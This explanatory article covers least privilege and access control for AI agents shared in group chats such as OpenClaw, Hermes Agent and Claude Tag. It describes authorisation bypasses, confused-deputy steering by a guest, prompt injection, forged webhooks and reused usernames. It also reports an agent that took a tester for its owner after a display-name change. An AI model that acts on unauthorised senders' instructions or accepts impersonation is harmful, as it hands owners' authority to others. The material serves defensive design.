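# Least privilege and access control for AI agents shared by several users

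## What a shared agent is and what there is to protect

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search files, send mail or run programs. Most agents serve one person, who sends it requests privately and connects their own accounts. A shared agent takes messages from everyone in a group chat or team channel and works for all of them with one set of tools. Access control for a shared agent means deciding who may make requests, who may redirect or stop its work, who may change its settings, and what it may read and do for each person.

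Several current systems work this way. Theagentstack's *OpenClaw Architecture* describes OpenClaw as an open-source assistant that people host themselves and reach through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and other messaging apps. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, has a similar design and connects to more than twenty messaging platforms. Slack offers agent sessions, which a team can find and follow from a single list. It also offers code channels, which it describes as temporary spaces where an agent and several colleagues work on one project. Anthropic launched Claude Tag, its shared agent for Slack, in beta on 23 June 2026. The company's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) calls it "multiplayer", meaning that one Claude per channel works with everyone in it, and anyone can pick up where the last person left off.

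Suppose a company keeps an agent like this in a team channel with four people. Ana set up the agent and is its owner, so she has full authority over it and its configuration. Ben is the operator on duty and may control the agent's work but not change who has access. Chloe is a member who talks to the agent and has few control rights. Dev is a contractor who is in the channel as a guest for one project. The agent can read the company's documents, send mail and run code.

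Three things can go wrong. The agent may take an action that nobody with the authority to approve it wanted, such as mailing an unfinished offer to a client because Dev asked. It may leak information, for example by quoting a salary file in a channel that Dev reads. Or its work may be disrupted, as when Chloe diverts an hour-long job that Ben started, or when a job goes wrong and nobody present has the right to end it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, lists three kinds of violation that roughly match these: unauthorised modification, unauthorised release and unauthorised denial of use. The match is loosest for actions, because sending an email changes no stored file but still can't be undone. These failures don't require a skilled attacker. OpenClaw's developers write that most failures amount to "someone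 messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

### One conversation, several writers

In a private chat, the agent works for the person writing the messages, so it is clear whose instructions count. In *From single-user to multi-party conversational AI*, krasserm observes that group agents typically keep this pattern and treat the room as a set of separate exchanges, each beginning when someone mentions the agent. But people in a group interrupt and correct each other, and they finish each other's requests.

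In a walk-through in Anthropic's *How it works*, Jordan asks Claude Tag for everything still open before a product launch. Four minutes later Sam writes in the same thread, without mentioning the agent, that it should include last week's vendor quotes, and the agent does so. Sam has changed a task that Jordan started, with a sentence that looks like ordinary conversation. If he had wondered in the thread whether the quotes were out of date, the agent would have had to guess whether that was a remark, a question or a new instruction.

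Some messages in the same stream are commands in a stricter sense. In OpenClaw and Hermes Agent a line such as /stop goes to the gateway, the program between the chat service and the model, and the gateway carries it out without asking the model anything. So a single text box serves for chatting with the agent, for directing it and for operating the machinery around it, and a designer who gives Dev the text box has given him access to all of that unless something further along the path distinguishes between them.

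### The path of a message

Say Chloe writes, "@agent, summarise the supplier contract and mail it to finance." The chat service delivers this to the gateway with her account identifier. According to Nous Research's *Gateway Internals*, Hermes Agent then does the following.

1. An adapter for the chat platform converts the message into a standard format.
2. The adapter checks whether the agent is already busy in this conversation. If so, it queues the message and signals an interruption, though a few commands, /stop among them, skip the queue.
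3. The gateway works out which stored conversation the message belongs to.
4. It checks whether the sender is authorised.
5. If the message is a slash command, the gateway executes it. Otherwise it starts the agent, or interrupts the agent if it is already running.
6. The reply goes back through the adapter to the chat.

A session is the stored conversation in step 3, together with its settings. Hermes Agent finds a session by a key that contains the platform, the type of chat and the chat's identifier. The documentation of openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, shows that the key for an OpenClaw group chat contains the group's identifier but no individual's, so everything Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev write goes into one session. This kind of key selects a conversation, and OpenClaw's developers warn against treating it as proof of authorization.

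A run starts in step 5 and is one continuous stretch of work from a request to its result or interruption. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides a run into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool use, reply delivery and storage. The gateway gives each run an identifier when it starts, which other programs can use to wait for the outcome.

Assembling the context means joining the agent's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the new request into one text for the model to read. The group-message flow documented by openskynet stores messages as context even when they don't mention the agent. When the model works for Chloe, the text it reads can therefore include a remark Dev made an hour earlier to nobody in particular.

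The model cannot open the contract itself, so it writes a structured request that names a tool and the tool's arguments. The surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or writes its answer. Chloe's message needs at least two requests, one to read the contract and one to send the mail. The gateway then posts the reply where all four people can see it. The run is then over, but the session remains. In Claude Tag, for example, Anthropic releases the isolated computing environment a few minutes after the agent finishes its turn and builds a new one when somebody replies, while the transcript persists throughout.

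Software can check the sender's account and refuse to start a run, or it can refuse to execute a tool request after the model has written it. OpenClaw checks that a tool's arguments match the expected format before execution, but a well-formed request to mail out the salary file would pass, so a permission check is also needed. In Claude Tag, a program called Agent Proxy does part of this checking. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity*, it compares most outgoing network requests with the administrator's rules and attaches the password or key itself, so the model never holds it.

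### Who someone is and what they may do

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines authenticating as verifying the identity of someone making a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to something. A principal is any entity that the system grants rights to and holds accountable. When Dev logs in, Slack authenticates him, so the gateway can fairly safely treat a message from his account as his. Neither his login nor his presence in the channel determines whether he may have the agent send mail.

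Security engineers set out the answers in an access matrix, with a row for each person, a column for each operation and the permission in the cell. For the example channel, part of one might look like this:

| | Ask a question | Have the agent send mail | Stop another person's run | Change who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (owner) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben (operator) | yes | yes | yes | no |
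| Chloe (member) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dev (guest) | about his project | no | no | no |

Each column of the matrix is an access control list, which names everyone who may perform that operation, and each row shows everything one person may do. Many gateways store much less than the full matrix and rely mainly on one allowlist, a list of the accounts that may use the agent. With only that list, the matrix shrinks to its first column, and anyone who passes the check gets all the other permissions too. OpenClaw's developers designed it for one trusted operator per gateway, and they tell users to assume that everyone who can message an agent with tools can steer the same set of permissions.

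They recommend separating people who do not trust each other by giving each group its own gateway and credentials. They accept a shared agent when all its users belong to one circle of trust, such as a company team, and the agent handles only business matters. Ana, Ben and Chloe meet that condition, but Dev probably does not. Giving him his own agent would protect the documents, but the group would lose the shared conversation that was the reason for putting an agent in the channel.

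Slack states more bluntly that guests cannot use AI apps or agents at all. Under that rule, every entry in Dev's row would be "no", but he could still read the agent's replies in the channel and write there himself. A Claude Tag session reads the channel's history, so his words may reach the model even if he can never address it.

### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper lists eight design principles, and the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize each in one line. Four of the principles apply directly to shared agents.

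Least privilege means working with only the powers a job requires. Chloe's request needs one contract and one email, but the agent handling it can read every document and run code. Whether that is excessive depends on who uses the agent. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent execute commands on the host computer without approval. OpenClaw's developers defend this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user, but the same setting would let Dev run commands there too. They also publish a more restrictive configuration that switches off command execution, file access and automation, and they advise turning tools back on one trusted agent at a time.

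The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless a rule permits it. Hermes Agent rejects any sender its rules don't admit, and OpenClaw ignores a stranger's private messages until someone approves a pairing code. But OpenClaw's developers note that if a channel's allowlist is empty, slash commands are effectively open to that channel. An owner who forgets to fill in the list therefore grants access by default, which the principle is meant to prevent.

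Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including access by unusual routes. Hermes Agent meets this requirement when it restarts with messages still in its queue, because it checks each sender's authorisation again before acting on them. It is less clear whether its ordinary path does so, because in the sequence that Nous Research gives, the adapter signals the interruption of a running agent in step 2, before the authorisation check in step 4. Unless the adapter itself rejects unauthorised senders, a person with no rights could interrupt someone else's run.

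Separation of privilege requires two keys for an action that would be too easy to misuse with one, and the slides give the example of launching a missile. For an agent, the second key is usually a human approval before a risky action, and Hermes Agent has the commands /approve and /deny for this. The protection depends on who may type them, because if Chloe can approve the mail she asked for, she can still send it without anyone else's agreement.

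### The confused deputy

An agent can break these rules without failing any check. The classic account of this problem predates AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story he describes as nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. A university lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describes what went wrong. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, but ordinary users did not. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

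The compiler was a deputy, a program acting for someone else, and it held authority from two sources. It could write to the user's directory because the user had asked it to, and to the billing file because its own job required it. A file's name didn't show which authority applied. Hardy's subtitle suggests that capabilities might have been invented for this case. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. If the user had needed to supply a ticket for the output file, and not just its name, they could not have supplied one for the billing file.

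A shared agent is in the compiler's position whenever it holds rights that some of its users lack. When Dev asks how his day rate compares with the other contractors', the document store lets the agent read the budget folder because the agent has permission, without checking whether Dev does. The compiler's users could supply a wrong file name in only one place, whereas an agent accepts any text from anyone in the channel and also reads web pages, emails and attachments on their behalf. Planting text in those sources to redirect the model is called prompt injection. It can let someone who has never joined the channel use the agent's authority, and OpenClaw's developers describe it as an unsolved problem.

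The channel adds a problem that Tymshare did not have, because other people can read the agent's answers. Ana is allowed to read the budget folder, so when she asks what the contractors cost, the agent can rightly use its access to answer her. But it posts the figures in the channel, where Dev can read them too.

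## Separating the right to talk from the right to control

Dev should be able to ask the agent about his project, but he doesn't need to reset its session or change the model it runs on. To separate these rights, Ana first needs a list of everything a person can do to the agent.

### Ten operations

The gateway commands in OpenClaw's *Slash commands* differ in what they change. /stop ends the current run, and /new and /reset replace the session. /approve answers the agent's request for permission to use a tool. /model changes a session setting, /allowlist edits the list of permitted people, /config rewrites the configuration file, and /restart restarts the program.

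People also interact with the agent without using commands. They read its replies, ask it for things, and steer it by sending another message to change the course of a run in progress.

Some commands cover more than one operation. `/stop` can end a user's own run or a colleague's, but ending a colleague's is a much greater power, so the two need separate permission entries. In Hermes Agent, `/approve` lets one dangerous command through, while `/approve always` adds that command to a permanent list of approved commands, which is closer to reconfiguring the agent than to approving an action.

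If the company puts all four people on a single allowlist and checks nothing else, each of them holds all ten rights, which makes 40 grants. Assigning the operations separately leaves 25:

| Operation | Ana (owner) | Ben (operator) | Chloe (member) | Dev (guest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read replies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ask | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Steer a run | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Stop one's own run | yes | yes | yes | yes |
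| Stop another person's run | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reset the session | yes | yes | no | no |
| Approve a tool action | yes | yes | no | no |
| Change session settings | yes | yes | no | no |
| Change the allowlist | yes | no | no | no |
| Restart or reconfigure | yes | no | no | no |
| Rights held | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The row for stopping another person's run is provisional, because there is a case for letting anyone halt a run that is doing damage.

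Ben doesn't get the last two rights because either one could give him everything else. If he can edit the allowlist, he can promote himself. He can do the same if he can reconfigure the agent. One of OpenClaw's examples for /debug, a command that temporarily overrides settings, replaces the list of people who may message the agent on WhatsApp. The right to change the allowlist also needs its own check. GitLab's *GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes how people who could give OpenClaw commands but did not own it could attempt to change a different channel's allowlist.

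Rights lower down the table overlap in a similar way. In Hermes Agent, the /yolo command turns off all approval prompts for dangerous commands. If Ana let Chloe change session settings and counted /yolo as one of them, Chloe would never need the right to approve anything. So before assigning a right, Ana has to check what else it would let the holder do.

### OpenClaw's four checks

OpenClaw spreads these rights over several lists and applies them in a fixed order, first checking who may reach the agent at all. The default for private messages is the pairing code, which expires after an hour according to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*. The owner can instead admit only people on a list, switch private messages off, or open them to everyone. To open them, the owner must add an asterisk to the list as a wildcard, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

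Groups use an allowlist by default, and according to OpenClaw's *Groups*, an empty allowlist blocks every message. If the owner doesn't set a separate list of group senders, several chat services use the list for private messages instead. Approval by pairing code doesn't carry over to groups, so Dev could chat with the agent privately but be unable to use it in the channel.

The mention requirement comes next and is on unless the owner turns it off. The agent responds to a group message only if the message mentions it or replies to one of its messages. Other messages become background context. This keeps the agent quiet during ordinary conversation but doesn't limit who can use it, because anyone who has passed the first check can mention the agent.

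A third setting, commands.allowFrom, lists the people whose commands the gateway will carry out. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes it as the only source of permission for commands once the owner has set it. If the owner leaves it unset, the gateway accepts commands from anyone the channel's allowlist or a pairing approval admits, so everyone who can talk to the agent can also command it.

That fallback matters most in a channel like Ana's. OpenClaw treats an open group policy, under which any member can trigger the agent, as normal for a private room of trusted colleagues. If Ana chooses that policy and writes no command list, Dev can send /reset when the allowlist is empty or contains a wildcard. Under the default policy, an empty allowlist would have prevented everyone in the group from triggering the agent.

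The last list, ownerAllowFrom, names the owners and is separate from the command list. It governs the commands that OpenClaw reserves for owners, including /config, /debug, /restart and /send, which sets the policy for sending messages. A separate channel setting, off by default, restricts these commands to senders who are on this list or have an equivalent administrator right inside the gateway. Until version 2026.4.21, an unset owner list could fall back to the channel's wildcard. OpenClaw ships with /restart on and with /config and /debug off. An owner who doesn't need those two in chat can leave them off and have less to guard.

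All four checks depend on the gateway identifying which account sent a message. The gateway then handles the message according to its form. Plain text goes to the model. A command must be the whole message, and if the sender is authorised, it skips both the queue and the model. A directive, such as /model or /think, can share a message with ordinary text, and the gateway removes it before passing the rest to the model. A directive sent alone changes the setting for the session, while one inside a longer message is only a hint for that message.

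When people without command rights try to use a command, the result depends on how they send it. If Dev sends /stop by itself, the gateway silently ignores it, and he may conclude that the agent is slow. If he puts a directive in a sentence, the gateway leaves it as plain text, so the setting doesn't change but the model still reads the words. He can also make the request in ordinary language. In OpenClaw, a user can restart with a command, but the model can also request a restart, so a check on the command alone doesn't block restarts requested through the model.

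### Two tiers in Hermes Agent

Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference* describes a simpler scheme. Hermes Agent divides the people on its allowlist into administrators, who can run every command, and regular users, who can run only /help, /whoami and any other commands the owner names. The owner can set different lists for private chats and groups. PraisonAI, another agent project, uses the same two tiers, and in its example the regular user can run only /help, /status and /whoami.

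Hermes Agent's restrictions on regular users are much safer than OpenClaw's when an update adds a command. In Hermes Agent, regular users can't run the new command until the owner allows it by name. In OpenClaw, everyone on the command list can run it unless the developers reserve it for owners.

But Hermes Agent applies the division only where the owner has named administrators. Otherwise, for compatibility with older installations, everyone on the allowlist can run every command. Dev could then type /yolo, or /update, which installs the latest version of the software. This is easy to miss. Nous Research's guide to setting up a team assistant on Telegram describes pasting colleagues' user IDs into a single list as one way to admit them. An owner who does that without naming an administrator gives all of those colleagues access to every command.

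Dev can check whether the channel has an administrator list by typing /whoami in it. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* says the command reports a person's level as admin, user or unrestricted. "Unrestricted" means the channel has no such list. OpenClaw's /whoami is less helpful because it shows only the sender's identifier and works only for people who already have command rights.

### What Slack leaves to the agent

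A gateway can't control the first row of the table, because the chat service decides who can read a channel. For code channels, Slack says its responsibility is limited to checking that an administrator has approved the agent's app and controlling who belongs to the channel. Every member can post, and the agent receives what they post. Whether the agent acts on a message depends on its provider's authorisation rules and on the sender's rights in systems such as the code repository.

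Slack reserves some operations for the agent's own account, such as setting the session's status and publishing links above the message box. This keeps members from altering what the agent displays, but it doesn't limit what they can tell it to do.

The company defends this division by saying that it can't determine whether a particular engineer may merge code into the main branch, while the agent can, and that a second set of rules in Slack would only give administrators duplicate controls to maintain. This argument is convincing for rights that depend on the repository, but weaker for steering, stopping and resetting, which depend on who wrote the message and who started the run. If the agent's provider has no rules for those actions, channel membership is the only control, and a code channel opened from a public channel is also public unless the agent or a user chooses otherwise.

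### Steering

A gateway can recognise and block the /reset command. Steering is harder to restrict, because any message can steer the agent. OpenClaw has a /steer command, but restricting it achieves little because OpenClaw also feeds ordinary messages into the active run by default.

According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the gateway holds new messages until the current tool calls have finished, then adds them to the text before the model continues. If all four people write during one tool call, the model reads their messages in order of arrival before its next decision. A tool call already under way continues, so a correction that arrives while the mail is going out comes too late.

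Each message carries its sender's name, so the model can see who wrote it, but a new message doesn't change the run's permissions. Suppose Ana uses OpenClaw's per-sender tool rules to let the agent run code for Ben but not for Dev. If Dev asks it to run a script, it can't. But if Ben starts a job and Dev writes "run the script in my folder first" during the run, Dev's request reaches the model while it has Ben's tools, and only the model's judgement can stop the script from running. For this reason, Dev may ask but not steer in the table.

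Claude Tag allows what the table denies Dev. Anthropic states that anyone in the channel can steer a running session by replying in its thread, whoever started it. The risk is smaller there because administrators set the agent's access for the whole channel. Sam gets no more access by steering Jordan's run than by starting his own, except to any personal connections Jordan has allowed for that task, though he can still spoil Jordan's work. Steering can therefore harm another user's work in any shared agent, but it lets people exceed their own access mainly where permissions differ from person to person.

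GitHub's command-line coding agent treats any message typed while it is working as steering, which is sensible for an agent with a single user. By default, OpenClaw applies much the same rule in chat rooms with several users.

The gateway can't reliably distinguish a remark from an instruction, but it can identify who started the run and who sent each new message. OpenClaw's *Steer* describes how the owner can use this by turning off collaborative steering, which is on by default. A message from anyone but the requester then waits and becomes a separate request with its sender's identity and permissions. The owner can also have the gateway refuse the message and suggest /followup, a command that requests a separate turn. Either way, Dev's script could run only with Dev's permissions.

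The setting treats everyone alike, so Ana can't use it to let Chloe, but not Dev, steer Ben's runs. She would need an additional check on each sender to do that. The setting does let everyone, including Dev, steer their own runs. This is arguably a better rule than the table's "no", under which Dev has to stop a run and start again to correct a typo.

Hermes Agent avoids the issue on Discord by giving each user in a shared channel a separate session by default, according to Nous Research. Chloe's messages then don't enter Ben's session, but the agent also can't use what Ben told it when it answers Chloe. In a Discord thread, the session belongs to the thread rather than to each user.

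In OpenClaw's interrupt mode, each new message ends the active run and starts another. Anyone allowed to ask a question can therefore stop a colleague's work, intentionally or not, even if they don't have access to the /stop command. A team that grants the right to stop runs separately from the right to talk can't use this mode in a shared session.

### Two flaws that turned talking into commanding

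OpenClaw's fallback for an unset command list is documented, and owners can avoid it. In 2026, two bugs in OpenClaw's code had a similar effect where owners had reason to think they were protected.

One concerned private messages on Slack. Owners could open these to everyone in the workspace, which is reasonable for an agent that answers general questions. OSV's *GHSA-v773-r54f-q32w* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, explains that when they did, the code for Slack's slash commands treated every sender of a private message as authorised. Anyone who could message the agent could therefore run privileged commands, regardless of the allowlists. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this by giving slash commands the same authorisation check as other incoming messages.

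Severity ratings for this flaw range from medium to critical on a ten-point scale. OSV's entry gives 4.8, based on a difficult attack with limited effects. *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14*, from the security company VulnCheck, gives 8.2. OSV's *CVE-2026-28392* (2026), a second entry for the same flaw, gives 9.8, but that figure looks out of date. The change log in *CVE-2026-28392* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), shows that VulnCheck replaced the assessment behind it after a day. The new assessment counts a serious effect on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. According to NVD, the flaw affects only installations whose owner has chosen the open setting.

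The other error concerned owners. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44991* (2026) lists three conditions that had to coincide:

1. The channel accepted messages from everyone, through a wildcard in its allowlist.
2. The channel's plugin required owner status for owner-only commands.
3. The configuration contained no explicit owner list.

When no owner list was set, OpenClaw used the channel's wildcard instead, so it treated every sender as an owner for commands such as /send, /config and /debug. The owner check was on and ran as intended, but the list it used matched everybody. GitLab rates the flaw 4.3. The flaw alone did not give access to the host computer or to owner-only tools, and /config and /debug worked only where someone had enabled them.

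Since version 2026.4.21, a wildcard that lets anyone talk to the agent no longer makes them an owner. For those who can't upgrade, GCVE's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026) advises naming the owners explicitly. OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789* describes a related mistake, in which /send checked whether a person could give commands but not whether that person was an owner. In another, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026), a wildcard in the owner list also applied outside its own channel.

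Falling back to the talk list lets someone who installs OpenClaw for personal use, with only their own account on the allowlist, use /stop without setting up a second list, as they would expect. A safer default would accept commands only from the person who set up the agent until that person authorized others. A lone user would notice no difference, and a team that forgot the second list would find out when Ben's first command failed.

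### How many roles are worth maintaining

Ten decisions per person are manageable for a team of four. For a team of thirty, Ana has to make 300 decisions and revisit them whenever someone joins, leaves or changes jobs. If she doesn't, the table will be out of date.

In the example, the ten operations need only four lists because they fall into four groups with identical entries. Everyone may read, ask and stop their own runs, and everyone but Dev may steer. Ana and Ben may stop other people's runs, reset, approve and change session settings. Only Ana may do the rest. These four lists produce all 25 grants, and channel membership can serve as the first list. Whoever adds a colleague can then choose a role instead of deciding on each operation separately.

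OpenClaw's existing lists can nearly achieve this. Suppose Ana switches on the owner check, names herself as owner, and puts herself and Ben on the command list. Three of the 40 entries are still wrong, because Chloe and Dev can't use /stop on their own runs and Dev can steer by default. The command list can't grant commands individually, so giving Chloe /stop would also give her /reset and /approve.

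Hermes Agent can grant /stop by name, but neither of its tiers suits Ben. As an administrator he would also get /restart and /update, and as a regular user he would have the same commands as Chloe and Dev. A list of command names also can't distinguish stopping your own run from stopping someone else's. The gateway has to check whether the person sending /stop is the one who requested the run.

Some chatbots allow finer control. Nautobot's *Access Grants* documents one whose administrators grant access by command and sub-command, and by organisation, channel and user. Even opening everything to one organisation takes three entries. Another of its examples is easier to maintain. Each of two teams has its own channel and its own group of commands, and everyone in a team's channel may use that team's commands, because the chat platform already controls who is there. That works when a whole team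 has the same rights, but Ana's channel mixes an owner, an operator, a member and a guest, so she also has to distinguish between people. OpenClaw lets an owner define a named group, such as operators, once and reuse it across channels.

Giving a right to too few people also causes problems. If Ben is ill and Ana is on a flight, nobody in the example can approve a tool action or reset a session that has gone wrong. The quick fix is to put everyone on the command list, but that change tends to stay in place after the emergency. If Chloe becomes a second operator instead, the total rises from 25 grants to 29, and Ana keeps control of the allowlist and the configuration.

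## Establishing who sent a message

Ana's table assigns rights to people, but the gateway receives only text and an account identifier. If it attaches the wrong identity to a message, it gives the sender someone else's rights, and no later check will catch the mistake. A safe procedure for identifying the sender has four steps.

1. Take the sender's identifier from the event in which the chat service delivers the message, after verifying that the event came from that service. Never take it from the message text.
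2. Use the permanent account number, not the display name or username.
3. Look up the role that belongs to that number.
4. If there is no match, refuse.

The text of a message doesn't establish who sent it, because Dev can type "Ana here, on a borrowed phone" as easily as Ana can. The chat service's event is better evidence, because the service fills in the sender after checking the login. But the gateway has to verify that the event is genuine. Some gateways fetch new messages themselves. Others wait for a webhook, a request that another program sends to the gateway's web address, and anyone who can reach that address can send a forged one.

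GitLab lists a flaw in OpenClaw's Telegram webhook mode, which is off by default. If the owner had not set a shared secret, OpenClaw accepted forged events and the sender numbers in them. An attacker could enter Ana's number and run commands as her, however carefully she had written the allowlist. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts ten failures to verify webhooks. The fixes check a cryptographic signature on every request.

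Step 3 is easy to implement only partially. According to OpenClaw's comparison of the two projects, Hermes Agent's security policy treats all authorised callers within one chat adapter as equally trusted. Its two tiers limit which commands people can type, but a regular user still talks to an agent that may have command-line access.

OpenClaw's plugin for Twitch, a streaming service, got step 4 wrong. Owners could list the permitted user IDs, but GitLab reports that the plugin admitted anyone who mentioned the agent if a second setting, for roles, was empty. OpenClaw handles a similar gap correctly elsewhere, since an allowlist entry that refers to a missing group admits nobody, according to its *Access groups*.

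### Names that change hands

*More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI) Identity Concepts* (Mahy, 2026, draft in progress) distinguishes between the identifiers that messaging systems use. A handle, such as @alice_smith, is for sharing with other people, and some services let its holder change it. An account identifier is internal and typically can't change. Group chats have their own identifiers.

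OpenClaw's adapter for Nextcloud Talk checked the sender's account identifier and display name against the allowlist, and accepted the sender if either matched. If Ana had listed "ben", Dev could have passed the check without any special rights by changing his display name to "ben".

OpenClaw's Telegram allowlists used to accept usernames, which could let in the wrong person without any attempt at impersonation. Telegram users can give up a username, and somebody else can then claim it, so an owner who listed @ben also admitted any later holder of that name. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) lists versions up to 2026.2.13 as affected and rates the flaw medium, with a score of 5.9 on one version of the severity scale and 6.9 on a newer one. NVD's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026) also records the 6.9. Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has accepted only numeric IDs in Telegram allowlists.

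The developers had matched usernames on purpose. Suwansathit and colleagues found a passing automated test that checked that the gateway admitted people listed by username. The fix kept the test but reversed the expected result, so the test now passes only if the gateway refuses them.

OpenClaw has a repair command that converts old lists by looking up each username's number on Telegram. It can only find the username's current holder. If @ben changed hands before Ana ran the command, she would give a stranger a permanent place on the list, so she should confirm the numbers with her colleagues.

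Suwansathit and colleagues attribute thirteen advisories, on services including Discord, Matrix and Google Chat, to changeable names. They blame a design that gives each adapter its own identity check, and argue that one shared function would have prevented all thirteen. OpenClaw now matches names on several services only if the owner enables the `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` setting.

Names that users can change can also mislead the model itself. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent mistook a tester for its owner after the tester changed their Discord display name.

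A permanent number still identifies only an account. If someone has taken over Ben's account, all four steps succeed, and asking that account for confirmation adds nothing. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes another case from the same experiments. Two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then asked the owner's Discord account, which might also have been compromised, to confirm its own identity. Ana should confirm any request to change the allowlist or the configuration by another route, such as a phone call, before making the change.

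### When a channel passed for a person

A more serious flaw affected OpenClaw's command list, commands.allowFrom. For each message, the gateway collected several identifiers that might belong to the sender and compared them with the list. It always included the value of a field called From. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026) explains that this field identifies something like a sender in some private chats, but identifies the conversation in groups, channels and threads.

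Suppose Ana had added her channel's identifier to the command list, thinking this would enable commands in that channel. The list is meant to contain senders, so the entry should have matched nobody, but in the affected versions it matched everyone in the channel. Dev could then have sent /reset, and Chloe could have approved her own mail, without forging anything.

The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.22-2 and was fixed in version 2026.2.23. OSV rates its severity as high (7.1). Owners who had listed only people were not exposed. The repaired gateway uses From only when the event has no sender fields and the value doesn't look like a conversation identifier. The developers also added tests to check that the gateway rejects conversation identifiers and that the private-message fallback still works.

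This flaw slightly weakens the case for a shared function, because the faulty code was shared and the advisory gives examples from both Discord and WhatsApp. A mistake in a shared check affects every service that uses it, although one repair also fixes them all.

Judging an identifier by its appearance is also unreliable. Mahy's draft proposes addresses that state their type, with /u/ for a user and /r/ for a room, so a program could reject a room on a list of people without guessing what the address refers to. OpenClaw's developers fixed a similar mistake again in BlueBubbles, a plugin for iMessage. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53860* (2026), people could match allowlist entries through information about the conversation before version 2026.5.7. OSV rates the flaw's severity at only 2.3 because it had limited effects and was difficult to exploit.

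### Admitting someone new

An agent that refuses unknown senders needs a way to admit new colleagues. Ana can enter their account identifiers or use pairing, which OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes. When Chloe first writes to the agent privately, the gateway withholds her message from the model and replies with an eight-character code. Ana approves the request in the control panel or by entering the code at the command line, and the gateway then stores Chloe's account identifier.

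The code connects the account to Chloe only if Ana hears the code from Chloe. If Ana instead approves whatever is waiting in the queue, she knows only that somebody wrote to the agent.

OpenClaw expires requests after one hour and allows three pending requests per channel account, ignoring further ones until a place is free. This limit protects Ana from a flood of requests, but three strangers can keep Chloe out for up to an hour. Dismissing a request removes it without blocking the sender, who can ask again.

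Nous Research's *Security* gives the same code length, expiry and limit for Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent also allows each user one request every ten minutes and locks approvals for an hour after five failed attempts. Its codes use 32 different characters, so about 1.1 trillion codes are possible. Guessing one is impractical, so an attacker would do better to persuade Ana to approve the wrong request.

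In OpenClaw, approving someone's pairing code at the command line lets them chat privately with the agent and, if the agent has no owner yet, also makes them its owner. Adding someone to the allowlist by hand doesn't make them an owner, so if Ana adds only herself that way and then approves Dev's code, Dev becomes the owner of her agent. The control panel is safer because it offers ownership as a separate choice. Ana can also name herself as owner during setup, before anyone pairs.

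### One person with several accounts

Chloe may use Slack at her desk and Telegram on her phone. OpenClaw doesn't translate identifiers between services, so Ana has to list both accounts, each under its own service. She can also enter an identifier for all services, but this is less safe because the same identifier could belong to a stranger on another service.

A separate setting, identityLinks, groups accounts such as telegram:123 and slack:U123 as one person. Chloe can then start a task in a private Telegram chat and have later replies delivered to another linked account. According to OpenClaw, this feature doesn't grant access or bypass an allowlist. If Chloe's Telegram account isn't on the allowlist, linking it to her Slack account won't give it access.

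Linking the wrong account can still expose private conversations, because linked accounts can share a session. If Ana linked Dev's Telegram account to Chloe's by mistake, and Dev could already use the agent on Telegram, he would join Chloe's private conversation with the agent. Only the owner should be able to add links, and Chloe should prove that each account is hers by sending a code from it.

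### Session keys select a conversation

According to openclaw.im, an unofficial copy of OpenClaw's documentation, the key for a private session can contain the agent, the service and the person's identifier. If Ana has linked Chloe's accounts, the name Ana chose for those accounts replaces that identifier. The key may name Chloe, but it only selects a conversation, as the key for a group chat does.

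By default, OpenClaw's session key doesn't identify a person, because everyone's private messages to an agent go into one main session. This is convenient for a single user with several devices, but OpenClaw's developers recommend a separate session for each sender once several people write to the agent.

Even a personal session key isn't enough to establish who sent a message. In one flaw from the GitLab list, programs with a valid token for OpenClaw's webhooks could choose the session key and so place messages in any session. A gateway that took permissions from the key would have given Chloe's rights to any program that supplied her key. The gateway therefore has to check the sender of each message, even in a session that only one person has used.

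### Messages without a clear sender

Some messages have no obvious human sender, or seem to have two. The following defaults suit a channel like Ana's:

| Source | Identity that counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarded or quoted text | The person who forwarded or quoted it | Treat it as material to read, never as a command |
| Another bot | The bot's own account | Ignore it unless the owner has given it a role |
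| Webhook from another program | The program, verified by a secret or signature | Allow one fixed task and no commands |
| Scheduled task | The person who created or last changed it | Check that person's role at every run |
| Someone who has left | None | Refuse on every service |

If Ana forwards a client's email and asks for a summary, the request is hers, and the client gains no rights even though the model reads his words. Similarly, Dev doesn't gain Ana's authority by quoting her "yes, go ahead" from last week. OpenClaw checks who may cause the agent to respond, which it calls trigger authorisation, separately from deciding what quoted text the model may see.

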